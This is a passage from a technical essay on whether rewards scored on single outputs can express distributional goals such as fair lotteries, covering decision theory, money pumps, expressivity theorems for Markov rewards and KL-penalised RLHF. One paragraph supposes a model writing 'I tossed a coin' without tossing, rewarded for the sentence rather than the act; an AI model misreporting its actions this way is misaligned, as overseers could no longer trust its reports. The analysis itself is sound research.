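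### Is the lottery in the output or in the policy?

Suppose an official asks a language model who should get the last place, and the model answers "Draw lots between Ann and Bob, with both of them watching". This output contains the lottery, so anyone who reads it can see the odds, compare it with "Give it to Ann", and score the two at 1.25 and 1. That is an ordinary sample-level reward, and a policy that recommends the draw every time earns the maximum. The policy doesn't need to be random, because the official will draw the lots.

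Now suppose the official wants a name and will act on whichever name the model gives. The policy is then the coin. It writes "Give it to Ann" with probability p and "Give it to Bob" with probability 1 − p. "Give it to Ann" reads the same whether p is ½ or 1, so a reward that favours the fair policy must take the policy's probabilities as an input. It has the form r(y, π) instead of r(y). One example is

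r(y, π) = 1 + π(Ann) × π(Bob)

Every answer from the fair policy gets a reward of 1.25, and every answer from the policy that always picks Ann gets 1. The average reward is 1 + p(1 − p), the same value that the simple welfare function from Epstein and Segal's class assigned to this lottery.

This is the redescription of outcomes in another notation, with "Ann, from an even draw" written as the pair (Ann, π). To a decision theorist the change is a matter of description, but it matters to a developer because the scorer now needs information about the policy as well as the output, so the reward is no longer sample-level. The earlier argument about V also applies. If r(y, π) = V(π), the average reward is V(π), so a reward that can depend on the policy in any way can express any goal with a numerical score. Whether "a suitable reward" can capture fairness therefore depends on what the reward may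 take as input.

A model could write "I tossed a coin and it chose Ann" every time without tossing one. If the reward for that sentence is 1.25, training will encourage the sentence and not the toss. But if the model runs a random-number program and the scorer receives the program's log, the lottery is again part of what the reward scores.

### Why stop after one toss?

The economist Peter Hammond developed the worry about endless tossing into a general argument for independence. According to *On The Independence Axiom*, an essay critical of the axiom, his 1988 result derives independence from two conditions. *Dynamic consistency* requires people to carry out the plans they made before some uncertainty was resolved. *Consequentialism* (here not the moral theory of that name) requires a choice to depend only on what can still happen. Bradley and Stefánsson make explicit a further assumption,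 *reduction*, that people rank a plan by the overall lottery it produces.

The welfare function W = u₁ + u₂ + u₁u₂ shows how these conditions conflict with a preference for the coin. Before the toss, the official compares two plans. The first gives Ann the place on heads and Bob the place on tails, so each has a chance of ½ and W is 1.25. The second also gives Bob the place on tails but requires another toss on heads, so Ann has a chance of ¼, Bob has a chance of ¾, and W is about 1.19. By reduction, the official plans to toss only once. But if the coin lands heads and only the future counts, giving Ann the place scores 1 and another toss scores 1.25, so the official abandons the plan and tosses again.

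Such an official is also easy to exploit. If someone charges 0.1 for each toss, the official will pay every time, and after ten tosses will have spent as much as the place is worth. Philosophers call a sequence of losing trades like this a money pump. Gustafsson (2022) argues that we can use money pumps to defend each axiom of expected utility.

Bradley and Stefánsson consider a harder case, in which the possible results aren't equally good. The official can give Carl the place outright or toss a coin between Ann and Bob, but tossing causes a small loss, so the winner gets 0.99 instead of 1. If the loss is small enough, a concern for equal chances favours the toss. Once the coin has landed, the choice is between 0.99 for the winner and 1 for Carl, so efficiency favours Carl. An official who foresees this would give Carl the place at the start and avoid the loss.

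### The parent who tosses once

People who expect to change their minds can respond in several ways. Lotito's *Dynamic inconsistency in choice and different models of dynamic choice* illustrates them with Hammond's example of someone who is thinking of trying an addictive drug. They would most like to take it for a while and then stop, and would rather never start than become an addict. But once they start, they will want to continue. A *myopic* person starts and becomes addicted. A *sophisticated* person predicts this and never starts. A *resolute* person starts, then stops as planned. Similarly, a myopic official keeps tossing, a sophisticated one gives the place away without a toss, and a resolute one tosses once and accepts the result.

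Resolve may be wishful thinking for someone facing addiction, but the official has a good reason to stop. The economist Mark Machina illustrated it in 1989 with a mother who has one treat and two children. She doesn't mind which child gets it, but she prefers to toss a coin. The coin favours Abigail, and Benjamin asks for another toss, pointing out that his mother prefers tossing to giving Abigail the treat. She replies that he has had his chance. Lotito explains the principle behind her reply, which is that a risk someone has already borne is "consumed" but still relevant.

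Epstein and Segal turn the mother's answer into a rule. After the toss, society should rank its options as it would have ranked them beforehand, with the branch that didn't happen still included. Suppose the coin has landed heads, so Bob's winning branch is gone. An option that now gives Ann and Bob utilities u₁ and u₂ counts as one half of a lottery whose other half was (0, 1). Their expected utilities are therefore ½u₁ and ½(1 + u₂). Putting these into W, multiplying by 4 and dropping the constant gives

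W* = 3u₁ + 2u₂ + u₁u₂

Ann's utility now has more weight than Bob's, because the branch that didn't happen was better for Bob. Giving Ann the place scores 3, tossing again scores 2.75, and giving Bob the place scores 2, so the official doesn't want to toss again.

The rule that prevents a second toss also prevents compensating the loser, unless the original plan included compensation. In another example from Epstein and Segal, two people draw lots for one indivisible unit of health, and there are two units of money to share. Health is worth 10 to either person, one unit of money is worth 2, and two units are worth 3. Social welfare is the product of the two expected utilities. The best plan is to draw lots for health and give each person one unit of money. Afterwards the winner has 12 and the loser has 2, a product of 24. Moving all the money to the loser would give them 10 and 3, a product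 of 30, but the updated function ranks this transfer below the original plan. Someone who thinks the loser now has a stronger claim to the money won't accept that ranking.

Bradley and Stefánsson object to a second toss because of its effect on the overall chances. If the official repeats the toss only when Ann wins, Bob's chance rises to ¾ and Ann's falls to ¼. Repeating it whoever wins would keep the chances equal, but then the first toss would have decided nothing. In the case with Carl, they argue that the toss has already benefited Ann and Bob by giving each a chance, and that giving Carl the place would destroy this benefit. The official therefore has a reason to keep to the plan after the coin has landed. This reasoning violates consequentialism if outcomes include only who gets the place, but formally satisfies it if they also include people's chances, so the answer to Hammond can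 rest on the same redescription as before.

*Process Fairness and Dynamic Consistency* (Trautmann and Wakker, 2010) also finds that caring about process can create dynamic inconsistencies, and it too turns to resolute choice to avoid them. As *Instrumental Rationality Without Separability* (2018) argues, money pumps don't show that people who violate independence are irrational by their own standards if those people value features of a prospect for their own sake. Hammond's proof is valid, but someone who prefers the coin for Diamond's reason already thinks that what could have happened matters, and so has no reason to accept the proof's consequentialist premise. They do have to keep to the result, however, because an official who tosses until Bob wins hasn't given Ann a fair chance.

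### Is the chance an illusion?

Fleurbaey has an objection to the coin that doesn't involve a sequence of choices. It starts with a device that has the winner's name written on it. If the name is Ann, using the device is the same as giving her the place. If the name is Bob, an impartial official should think the result equally good, so it shouldn't matter if nobody can read the name. Fleurbaey argues that a coin is like this device because the way it leaves the hand determines how it will land. The loser's hope and the winner's fear are therefore both false. An omniscient observer would see the place go to one of two people with equal claims, just as if the official had given it directly, and the official should judge the coin as that observer would. Fleurbaey thinks a truly random device makes no difference, since one person will still win and the other will still lose.

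The comparison fits language models well, because the software that samples their tokens commonly uses a pseudorandom generator, which calculates numbers from a starting value called the seed. With the same seed, prompt and computing conditions, the model gives the same name each time.

A defender of the coin can reply that Bob objects to having had no chance, not to which person won, and that whether he had a chance may depend on whether the person who chose the device could read the name. On this view, a fair chance depends on what the official knows and controls. Bradley and Stefánsson can't give quite this reply, because they define chance as an objective probability, not a degree of belief. Their definition suits radioactive decay better than a coin or a seed.

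Fleurbaey still sees a use for fair draws. Hope and fear affect how well people's lives go, so someone who had an even chance for a month and then lost has had a better month than someone who never had a chance. On this view, a late draw is better than an early one. He also considers the suggestion that a toss loses its value if the prize arrives by post without explanation. Applicants who never learn that a model drew their names are in the same position. He answers that an evaluator may count the effects a draw would have had if people had known about it. He also values draws because they protect against favouritism, but a model's draw does this only if someone can check how it was made.

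### Fairness across branches

Besides ruling out a second toss, commitment can let people make up for a disadvantage in one possible future with an advantage in another. Suppose Ann and Bob run a theatre company and must choose a play. Bob's favourite is worth 1 to him and nothing to Ann. Ann's favourite is worth 0.8 to her and nothing to Bob. Bob's play scores higher on the function W, by 1 to 0.8.

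If there is also an 80% chance that a festival will invite the company to perform a different play, worth 1 to Bob and nothing to Ann, they need to choose a play only for the other 20%. If they choose Bob's, he has an expected utility of 1 and she has 0, so W is 1. If they choose Ann's, she has 0.16 and he has 0.8, so W is about 1.09. They therefore agree on Ann's play. Adding the same chance of a festival to both options has reversed the ranking of the two plays, which violates independence.

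If the invitation doesn't come and the company considers only what can still happen, it would pay a small fee to switch to Bob's play. But Bob did well in the more likely branch, and Ann's play was the company's way of being fair to her across both branches. If the company's members follow the policy they agreed on, they refuse the switch and nobody can exploit them. *On The Independence Axiom* connects violations of independence with *updateless decision theory*, in which an agent follows the policy that was best before it learned which branch it was in.

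Bob might reply that he never received the invitation and shouldn't have to give anything up for it. He might also ask when the policy began, since they would have chosen his play if they had first discussed plays after the festival turned them down. Epstein and Segal's theory similarly doesn't specify the starting time or people's weights at that time. For a coin toss, the natural starting point is when both people agree to it. It's harder to find one for good and bad luck in general, so commitment is a stronger defence of an agreed toss than of fairness across everything that might have happened.

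### Asking the model again

A user who can ask a model the same question repeatedly can do what Benjamin asked his mother to do. Suppose a model picks Ann or Bob with equal probability, and the official privately prefers Bob. The official asks once. If the answer is Bob, the official stops. If it is Ann, the official asks again in a new conversation and accepts the second answer. Bob's chance is

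½ + ½ × ½ = ¾

Bob has the same 75% chance if he takes two answers and keeps his favourite. With up to n independent answers, his chance is 1 − (½)ⁿ. In the table below, W is the score of the overall lottery.

| Maximum number of answers | Bob's chance | Ann's chance | W |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% | 1.25 |
| 2 | 75% | 25% | 1.19 |
| 3 | 87.5% | 12.5% | 1.11 |
| 5 | 96.9% | 3.1% | 1.03 |
| 10 | 99.9% | 0.1% | 1.00 |

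The model's policy is exactly fair throughout. The reward r(y, π) given above would be 1.25 for every one of these answers, even though Ann's real chance is almost zero by the tenth. Her chance depends on the whole procedure, including the official's rule for when to stop. Redrawing is harmless when someone wants several story ideas, but here it defeats the purpose of the draw.

If the official asks again in the same conversation, the prompt includes the first answer, so the policy can be random the first time and certain the second, like the mother who tosses once. It can't do this in a new conversation with an identical prompt, because a policy assigns one set of probabilities to each prompt. Someone must then record the result outside the model and attach it to the case, because otherwise the official could get a new draw by rewording the question. Or the model can recommend that the official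 draw lots with Ann and Bob watching. If the official asks again, the model gives the same recommendation, and Ann can object if the official tries to draw twice.

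## Which goals can no reward on single outputs express?

A reward that takes the policy's probabilities as an input can express any goal with a numerical score. A sample-level reward can provably express only some of these goals. The proofs below leave out the KL penalty for moving away from the reference policy because it depends on the policy's probabilities.

### What counts as expressing a goal?

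Suppose a developer wants a model that names Ann half the time and Bob half the time. A reward could meet any of three standards for expressing this goal, from the loosest to the strictest:

- *An optimum:* no policy has a higher expected reward than the fair one.
- *The only optimum:* every other policy has a lower expected reward than the fair one.
- *The right ranking:* expected reward orders all policies as the developer does, so that a 60–40 policy beats a 90–10 policy, and so on.

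Making the intended policy optimal is too weak a test of whether a reward expresses a goal. A reward of 1 for every output makes the fair policy optimal, but it also makes "always Ann" and every other policy optimal, so it would count as expressing every goal.

Skalse and Abate (2024) mostly require a reward to rank policies correctly in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*. Training rarely finds the best policy in complex problems, so the reward has to favour the better of two imperfect ones. Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) make a similar point in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, using a small grid that contains a goal square and a fire. If a designer specifies only the quickest route to the goal, the specification doesn't determine whether walking into the fire is worse than standing still.

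A developer also may not need a reward that ranks every policy correctly. Someone who could reliably get a fair policy would not care how the reward orders the unfair ones. For each goal, it is therefore worth asking separately whether a reward can make the right policy the only optimum and whether it can rank all policies correctly.

### Why a mixture is never the only optimum

For one prompt, expected reward is J(π) = Σ π(y) r(y), which is linear in the policy's probabilities. Suppose a policy π is optimal, with expected reward M.

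1. No output earns more than M, because a policy that always produced that output would beat π.
2. The rewards of π's outputs average M, and none is above M. So every output that π ever produces earns exactly M.
3. Any other policy that uses only those outputs also has an expected reward of M, so it is optimal too.

If a reward on single outputs makes the fair policy optimal, it also makes the 90–10 policy, "always Ann" and "always Bob" optimal. Only a policy that gives the same output every time can be the unique optimum.

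Linearity restricts rankings even more. If the model names Ann with probability p, then

J = r(Bob) + p [r(Ann) − r(Bob)]

This is a straight line in p, so it rises, falls or stays level. Whatever numbers the developer picks, only three rankings are possible: more Ann is better, less Ann is better, or all policies are equally good. Neither "the closer to half, the better" nor "at least 30% Ann" is one of them.

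Skalse and Abate give the example of rock-paper-scissors. No reward makes "play each with equal probability" the only optimum, because any reward under which that policy is optimal also makes "always rock" optimal. Yet people have a good reason to play randomly, which is that an opponent may notice a pattern. Suppose a win is worth 1 and a loss −1, and the opponent knows our probabilities. Our expected score is then the lowest of three numbers:

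- P(scissors) − P(rock), if the opponent plays paper
- P(paper) − P(scissors), if the opponent plays rock
- P(rock) − P(paper), if the opponent plays scissors

In rock-paper-scissors, a policy's expected scores against rock, paper and scissors always add up to zero, so the lowest is at most zero, and it equals zero only when the policy plays all three moves with equal probability. Someone who plays rock half the time and the others a quarter each has an expected score of −1/4 against an opponent who replies with paper. Maximizing the lowest score singles out the random policy because the opponent's move depends on the policy. Against an opponent who plays at random regardless, every policy has an expected score of zero.

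A reward that scores the two answers equally can't correct an unfair model. It creates no incentive to move away from a fair split, but it also creates none to move away from naming Ann 90% of the time.

### The best available reward is a tie

For many distribution-level goals, it is possible to construct a reward on single outputs that makes the best policy optimal. Each output's reward is the rate at which the goal's score for the policy rises as that output's probability rises, measured at the best policy. At that policy, moving a little probability from one output to another can't raise the score, so all the outputs it uses must have the same reward, and no unused output can have a higher one. The best policy is therefore optimal under these rewards, but it ties with every other policy over the same outputs.

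The welfare function from the discussion of Diamond's coin is W = u₁ + u₂ + u₁u₂, with u₁ = π(Ann) and u₂ = π(Bob). W increases with π(Ann) at a rate of 1 + π(Bob), and with π(Bob) at a rate of 1 + π(Ann). Both rates are 1.5 at the fair coin. If each answer earns a reward of 1.5, every policy has an expected reward of 1.5, even though W is higher for the fair coin than for "always Ann".

The same thing happens when the claims are unequal. When the place was worth 3 to person 1 and 1 to person 2, the best lottery under W gave person 1 a chance of 5/6. The expected utilities are 2.5 and 1/6. The rate for naming person 1 is 3 × (1 + 1/6) = 3.5, and the rate for naming person 2 is 1 + 2.5 = 3.5. So both answers earn the same under the reward that supports this five-to-one lottery, just as they do under the reward that supports a fair coin. Someone who saw only the rewards could not tell which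 proportion the developer wanted, or even that one person stood to gain three times as much.

In *Towards Scalable General Utility Reinforcement Learning*, Barakat, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025) call these rates a pseudo-reward because they depend on what the policy currently does. For equal claims, the rates are as follows.

| Current chance of "Ann" | Pseudo-reward for "Ann" | Pseudo-reward for "Bob" | Best policy if the developer freezes these numbers |
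|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.7 | 1.3 | Always "Ann" |
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 | Any |
| 0.7 | 1.3 | 1.7 | Always "Bob" |
| 0.9 | 1.1 | 1.9 | Always "Bob" |

As long as the rewards for the two names are updated as the policy changes, they push each name's probability back towards one half, whether it is too high or too low. A developer who fixes the rewards at any one point gets a sample-level reward, which either pushes the policy all the way to one name or doesn't push it at all.

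### Harsanyi's theorem for rewards

Developers often care about several things at once, such as harmlessness and helpfulness, or the satisfaction of several groups of users. Suppose that each has its own reward, R₁ to Rₖ, and that a policy's expected values on them are J₁ to Jₖ. The developer has some rule for ranking policies by these k numbers. Skalse and Abate proved that if any single reward produces the same ranking, then a weighted sum of the original rewards does:

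R = w₁R₁ + … + wₖRₖ

Skalse and Abate present this as an analogue of Harsanyi's theorem, with rewards in place of individuals. The reasoning is easiest to follow for one prompt. Two policies with the same k averages tie under the developer's rule, so they must also tie under the single reward. The average of each reward, including the single one, is a linear function of the policy's probabilities. If a linear function can't change while k others stay fixed, it must be a weighted sum of them plus a constant. Harsanyi assumed that society could compare every lottery over finitely many outcomes. Skalse and Abate needed a longer proof because an agent that acts forever has infinitely many possible histories, and its policies can produce only some of the lotteries over them.

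A reward on single outputs therefore can't express rules that don't amount to a weighted sum. One such rule is *max-min*, which judges a policy by the lowest of the k averages. Suppose two groups of users each value their own favourite answer at 1 and the other group's at 0. If the model gives the first group's favourite with probability p and the second group's otherwise, the lower average is the smaller of p and 1 − p, which is highest at p = 1/2. A weighted sum, w₁p + w₂(1 − p), is highest when the model always gives the favourite of the group with the larger weight. If the weights are equal, every value of p scores the same.

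If a compromise answer exists that both groups value at 0.6, always giving that answer is the best policy under max-min. Averaging the two groups' values also selects it, by 0.6 to 0.5, but still ranks other policies incorrectly. Skalse and Abate found that a single reward can reproduce the max-min ranking only if one of the rewards being combined has the lowest average under every policy, so that the others never affect the minimum.

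A *lexicographic* rule compares policies on one reward and uses the next only to break ties. Suppose an output is either harmful or not, helpfulness runs from 0 to 1, and the developer puts harmlessness first. A reward of K for a harmless output, plus its helpfulness, has the right optimum for any K above 1, because every harmless output then scores higher than every harmful one. But the reward can still rank imperfect policies wrongly. Suppose one policy is never harmful and has a helpfulness of 0.5, while another always has a helpfulness of 1 but is harmful once in a hundred answers. The lexicographic rule ranks the harmless policy higher, but the reward does so only if K is above 50. If harm occurs once in a thousand answers, K must be above 500, and since the required K grows without limit as harm becomes rarer, no finite K works for every rate of harm.

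Rewards on single outputs cannot express thresholds either, for another reason. Suppose a library wants a model to recommend the best books it can, as long as at least half of its recommendations are by local authors. The best local book has a quality of 1 and the best foreign book has a quality of 3. Recommending each half the time meets the quota with an average quality of 2. Always recommending the local book also meets it, but with a quality of 1, and always recommending the foreign book breaks it. The library therefore prefers the even mix to either book alone, whereas an expected reward would rank the mix between them. Bowling and colleagues use a similar example to show that such constraints violate independence, and another to show that they violate continuity.

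The library could try a bonus for local books. With a bonus of 1.9, the best policy always recommends the foreign book, and with a bonus of 2.1 it always recommends the local one. With a bonus of 2, both books earn 3, so every policy scores the same.

Several rewards, each with its own minimum average, can express more goals than their sum can. Miura (2023), in *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward*, considers finite lists of acceptable and unacceptable policies. A single reward with a minimum average can separate the lists if and only if no mixture of acceptable policies coincides with a mixture of unacceptable ones. It therefore cannot separate the fair coin from "always Ann" and "always Bob", because the coin is a mixture of the two. Several rewards, each with a minimum, can separate the lists if and only if no unacceptable policy is a mixture of acceptable ones. The coin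 example meets this condition, and two minimums are enough: Ann's average must be at least one half, and so must Bob's. But this only helps a developer who can check averages, which cannot be read from a single output.

### What if the reward depends on the whole output?

Most of these theorems concern *Markov* rewards, which score each step of a task from the current state and action alone. A language model's output is also a series of steps, one for each token. If the state is the prompt and all the text so far, the reward for the last token can depend on the whole output, so some of the limits disappear.

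Abel and colleagues considered three ways of describing a task: as a set of acceptable policies, as an ordering of policies, and as an ordering of trajectories. They proved that for each there are tasks that no Markov reward expresses. In their clearest example, an agent passes through two states with the same two actions available, and has to take a different action in each. Call the actions a and b. Two policies are acceptable, "a then b" and "b then a". Suppose for simplicity that the agent visits each state once. The reward scores each state separately, so

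[r₁(a) + r₂(b)] + [r₁(b) + r₂(a)] = [r₁(a) + r₂(a)] + [r₁(b) + r₂(b)]

The left side is the total for the two acceptable policies, and the right side is the total for the two unacceptable ones. If both acceptable policies reach the maximum, the unacceptable ones must reach it too. The task "always move in the same direction" fails in the same way. Abel and colleagues drew random sets of acceptable policies in small environments, 200 per setting, and found that in nearly every setting some sets had no suitable reward.

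A reward on the whole output handles this example by giving 1 to "ab" and "ba", and 0 to "aa" and "bb".

Risk aversion is similar. Skalse and Abate compare a policy that reliably earns 5 with one that earns 11 half the time and 0 otherwise. The gamble has the higher average, 5.5, but many people would choose the safe policy. Taking the square root of each outcome before averaging reverses the order, giving the safe policy about 2.24 and the gamble 1.66. Skalse and Abate proved that under the usual discount rates, no Markov reward can transform the total this way for all possible trajectories, because the value of one more point would depend on how many the agent already had. They note an exception for tree-shaped environments, where each state has only one possible past. Text has this shape because the text so far contains every earlier step. A developer can therefore score a finished output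 by the square root of its value.

Bowling and colleagues tested the *reward hypothesis*, Richard Sutton's proposal that maximising expected cumulative reward can capture everything we mean by goals. They state that a Markov reward exists if and only if the designer's preferences satisfy the four expected-utility axioms and a fifth, *temporal γ-indifference*. This fifth axiom requires that adding the same step to the start of two histories multiplies the strength of the preference between them by a factor γ between 0 and 1, which may depend on the step. Preferences about letters can break this rule, since "Yours faithfully" may be a better ending than "Cheers" after "Dear Sir" and a worse one after "Hi". Multiplying the preference between two endings by a positive number or zero can't reverse it, but changing the opening can.

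The fifth axiom isn't necessary if the reward may depend on the whole history. The reward for each step can then be defined as the change in utility from that step, so the rewards add up to the utility of the finished text. The original four axioms, including independence, are still needed. A reward that depends on the whole output can capture how its parts fit together, but not how often the output occurs.

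A reward on single outputs also can't express how answers to different prompts should fit together. Suppose half the users ask "Ann or Bob?" and half ask "Bob or Ann?" about two equal applicants. The developer wants the model to name the same person either way, and doesn't mind which. If "Ann" and "Bob" earn the same reward under both prompts, a model that always repeats the first name it reads also earns the maximum. This is the example with actions a and b again, with prompts in place of states. The developer could reward "Ann" more, which would make "always Ann" the only optimum, but that means choosing arbitrarily between the applicants. To avoid that choice, the developer has to score both answers together.

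A related limit applies to instructions about what an agent could do, such as "always be able to return to the start". Skalse and Abate call these *modal* tasks. In any one known environment, an ordinary reward can express them, because a designer can list the states from which the agent can return. A fair chance also depends on what could have happened, but whether Bob might have won depends on the policy that training is changing, so the designer can't make a fixed list.

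### Sorting the goals

A reward on single outputs can express some goals that sound distributional. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which describes how the company wants its Claude models to behave, includes an exercise in which the model imagines 1,000 different users sending the same message. In one example, the message asks which household chemicals make a dangerous gas when combined. Most senders are probably curious or concerned about safety, the information is easy to find, and a warning gives the few malicious ones little help. The company concludes that the model's choices about how to respond are "more like policies than individual choices".

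This describes a distribution over senders, not over outputs. Suppose that 990 of 1,000 senders each gain 1 from a safety warning and the other 10 each use it to do harm worth 5. The average benefit is (990 − 50)/1,000 = 0.94, which can serve as the warning's reward. The same calculation covers rare catastrophes. Anthropic notes that some tasks may be so risky that the model should decline even if only one user in a million could misuse them. If that user does harm worth 10 million and everyone else gains 1, the average is about −9, below the 0 for a refusal. A scorer who knows the mix of people sending a prompt can therefore apply this policy-level reasoning to one output at a time.

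The same document also contains a concern about answers taken together. Anthropic wants its model to avoid a "homogenization of views", given how many people it talks to. If a million people ask the same open question and all get the same defensible opinion, the problem is the uniformity, since each answer is acceptable on its own. A reward on single outputs can help by favouring answers that set out several views, but it can't favour giving different people different answers.

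The table sorts the main examples for a single prompt. It assumes that each goal has a single best policy.

| Goal | What it scores | Can a sample-level reward make the right policy the only optimum? | Can it rank all policies correctly? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average benefit to everyone who might send the prompt | Σ π(y) b(y), where b(y) is the average benefit of output y across senders | Yes | Yes |
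| Caution about whole outcomes | Σ π(y) √v(y), where v(y) is the value of output y | Yes | Yes |
| Equality within each result | The average of each result's equality score | Yes | Yes |
| Harmlessness first, then helpfulness | Two averages, compared in order | Yes | No |
| Average of the worst tenth of results | The lower tail of the distribution of results | Yes | No |
| Lowest of the groups' expected utilities | The smallest of the groups' averages | Only if the best policy never varies | No, unless one group always does worst |
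| Equal chances | For example, 1 + π(Ann) π(Bob) | No | No |
| A required mixture | For example, how far π(local) is from one half | No | No |
| Entropy | −Σ π(y) log π(y) | No | No |

For most of these goals, whether a reward on single outputs can express them depends on when the developer takes the average. If the developer applies a curved function to each result and then averages, as the ex post egalitarian does, the function's value at each result can serve as the reward. If the developer averages first and then applies the function, as the ex ante egalitarian does, no reward on single outputs can reproduce the resulting ranking of policies.

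*Entropy* measures how spread out a probability distribution is. For policies over a given list of outputs, it is highest when all the outputs are equally likely and zero when one is certain. A high-entropy policy spreads probability over more than one output, so it can't be the only optimum under a reward on single outputs.

Tail averages are less clear-cut. Suppose good outputs are worth 1 and bad ones 0, and a developer scores a policy by the average of its worst tenth of outputs. A policy that goes wrong 20% of the time scores 0, as does one that goes wrong 50% of the time, while one that goes wrong 5% of the time scores 0.5. Expected reward changes linearly with the error rate, so if it ranks the first two policies equally, it must rank the third equal to them as well. It therefore can't reproduce the tail average's ranking. But the best policy by the tail average is one that never goes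 wrong, and a reward on single outputs can make that policy the only optimum.

When a policy is judged by its best results, randomizing can score higher than always making the same choice. Suppose a model advises a funder on which of two projects to support. The first always pays 1. The second pays 2 with a probability of 5% and nothing otherwise. If the score is the average of the best tenth of results, always recommending the first project scores 1. Always recommending the second also scores 1, since half of its best tenth are twos and half are zeros. If the model recommends each project half the time, there is a 2.5% chance of 2 and a 50% chance of 1. The best tenth then averages 0.25 × 2 + 0.75 × 1 = 1.25, which is higher than the score for either project alone.

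This scoring rule overweights small chances of a good result. Lepel and Barakat (2024), in *Policy Gradients for Cumulative Prospect Theory in Reinforcement Learning*, study a wider family of such rules, which psychologists developed to describe how people judge risks. The best policy under these rules may have to be random, which Lepel and Barakat attribute to the weighting of probabilities. Under expected utility, by contrast, at least one of the best policies never randomises, however risk-averse or risk-seeking the utility function is.

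### Scoring the policy directly

Researchers have a formal setting for the goals that rewards can't express, called *reinforcement learning with general utilities*. It starts from the policy's *occupancy measure*, λ, which records how often the agent takes each action in each state, with less weight on later steps. When a model answers a single prompt and we treat the whole output as one action, λ is just the list of output probabilities. The objective is

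maximise F(λ)

where F can be any function of these frequencies. Ordinary reinforcement learning is the special case in which F is linear, that is, F(λ) = Σ r(s, a) λ(s, a) for states s and actions a. Zhang, Koppel and colleagues (2020), in *Variational Policy Gradient Method for Reinforcement Learning with General Utilities*, give examples in which F isn't linear. One is the entropy of the states an agent visits, which encourages it to explore. Another is the distance between its frequencies and those of an expert it should imitate. A third is reward minus a penalty for breaking a limit on average cost.

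Leaving linear objectives has a price. Many reinforcement learning algorithms rely on Bellman's equation, which calculates the value V of a state from the values of the states that can follow it:

V(s) = max over actions a of [r(s, a) + γ × expected V(next state)]

Here γ is a discount on later rewards. The equation lets an algorithm work backwards, finding the best action in the last state and then in the one before, without having to revise the choices already made. This works because rewards add up, so the value of an action doesn't depend on what the policy does elsewhere.

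With a general F, the value of an action can depend on what the policy does in other situations. Suppose that the request to choose between Ann and Bob is equally likely to arrive in the morning or the afternoon, that the prompt gives the time, and that W scores the overall chances. If the policy always names Ann in the morning, naming Bob in the afternoon brings W to 1.25, and naming Ann leaves it at 1. If the policy always names Bob in the morning, the afternoon scores are reversed. Naming Ann in the afternoon therefore has no value independent of the morning choice, so the equation has nothing to calculate. As Zhang and colleagues put it, the value function is not even well defined for general utilities.

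When the mother refused Benjamin a second coin toss, her choice also depended on what could have happened in the first. Hammond's consequentialism rules out this dependence on outcomes that are no longer possible, and Bellman's equation holds only without it.

Other methods can still train for these goals. Zhang and colleagues adjust the policy directly, in the direction that raises F. They proved that when F is concave, their method reaches the best policy in environments with finitely many states, even though F may not be concave in the policy itself. Barakat and colleagues use an algorithm that estimates the current frequencies, calculates the pseudo-reward from them, takes one ordinary training step with it and repeats. Keeping a separate count for every state and action is impractical when there are very many, so they fit a model of the frequencies to the states that the policy visits.

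For constraints such as the library's quota, the bonus can instead change during training. In *Robust General Utility for Reinforcement Learning*, Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026) write a constrained problem as a contest between the policy and an opponent. The policy minimises a loss that includes a weighted penalty for each constraint, and the opponent sets the weights to make that loss as high as possible. For any fixed weights the problem is linear, as it was for the library with a fixed bonus. The non-linearity comes from the opponent, which raises a weight when the policy breaks that limit and lowers it when there is room to spare. Liu, Wu and colleagues tested one of their algorithms on the safety alignment of a language model.

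No single formalism is the best choice for every goal. *On The Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning* compares 17 of them by the rankings of policies they can produce. Some can express everything that the formalisms below them in expressivity can, but the researchers suspect that none of these is practical to optimise in general. Among the more practical ones, several can each express a task that the others can't. One of these is a reward with an added term that depends on the policy's own probabilities.

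## Does keeping the model close to its starting point restore the missing goals?

RLHF subtracts a KL penalty for moving away from the reference policy. This penalty depends on the policy's own probabilities, so the proof that a mixture is never the only optimum doesn't apply. With the penalty, a reward on single outputs can make a fair coin flip between two outputs the only optimal policy. But that reward has to cancel out any bias the reference policy has toward one output, and human comparisons contain no information about that bias.

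### What the penalty does to the score

KL stands for Kullback–Leibler, after the two statisticians who published the measure in 1951. For one prompt, the divergence of a policy π from the reference policy π_ref is

KL(π, π_ref) = Σ π(y) log[π(y)/π_ref(y)]

It is zero when the two policies are identical and positive otherwise. Training then maximises

J_β(π) = Σ π(y) r(y) − β KL(π, π_ref)

The average reward is still linear in the policy's probabilities, but the penalty adds a term −β π(y) log π(y) for each output, which curves downwards everywhere. This makes the objective strictly concave. If two different policies have the same score, the policy halfway between them has a higher one, so there can be only one best policy.

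The table gives the scores when "Ann" and "Bob" both earn a reward of 1 and β is 0.1.

| Policy | Reference names Ann 50% of the time | Reference names Ann 90% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Always "Ann" | 0.93 | 0.99 |
| "Ann" 90% of the time | 0.96 | 1.00 |
| Fair coin | 1.00 | 0.95 |
| Always "Bob" | 0.93 | 0.77 |

When the reference policy tosses a fair coin, the scores agree with Diamond that the two certain policies are equally good and the coin is better than either. They agree only because the reference is already even. When the reference favours Ann, the best policy favours her to the same degree, and even "always Ann" scores higher than the fair coin.

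Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, point out that one can fold the penalty into the reward, which becomes

r(y) + β[log π_ref(y) − log π(y)]

The more often the policy names Ann, the less reward it gets for naming her, so the reward has the form r(y, π). The reward model still scores one output at a time, and the dependence on π comes from the penalty.

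### The best policy, and a reward for any target

At the best policy, moving a little probability from one output to another can't raise the score. The rate at which J_β rises with π(y) must therefore be the same number, c, for every output:

r(y) − β log[π(y)/π_ref(y)] − β = c

Solving for π(y) gives

π*(y) = π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β) / Z

where Z is the constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) sets out this derivation. Dymetman (2026), in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, uses a shorter one, which also shows how the objective ranks every other policy. Substituting π* into the objective and rearranging gives

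J_β(π) = β log Z − β KL(π, π*)

The first term is the same for all policies, so a policy's score depends only on how far it is from π*. Korbak and colleagues read the formula as Bayesian updating, in which the reference policy is the prior belief and exp(r(y)/β) is the evidence.

The formula also works backwards. Suppose a developer wants the policy to have some particular probabilities q(y). Set the reward to

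r(y) = β log[q(y)/π_ref(y)]

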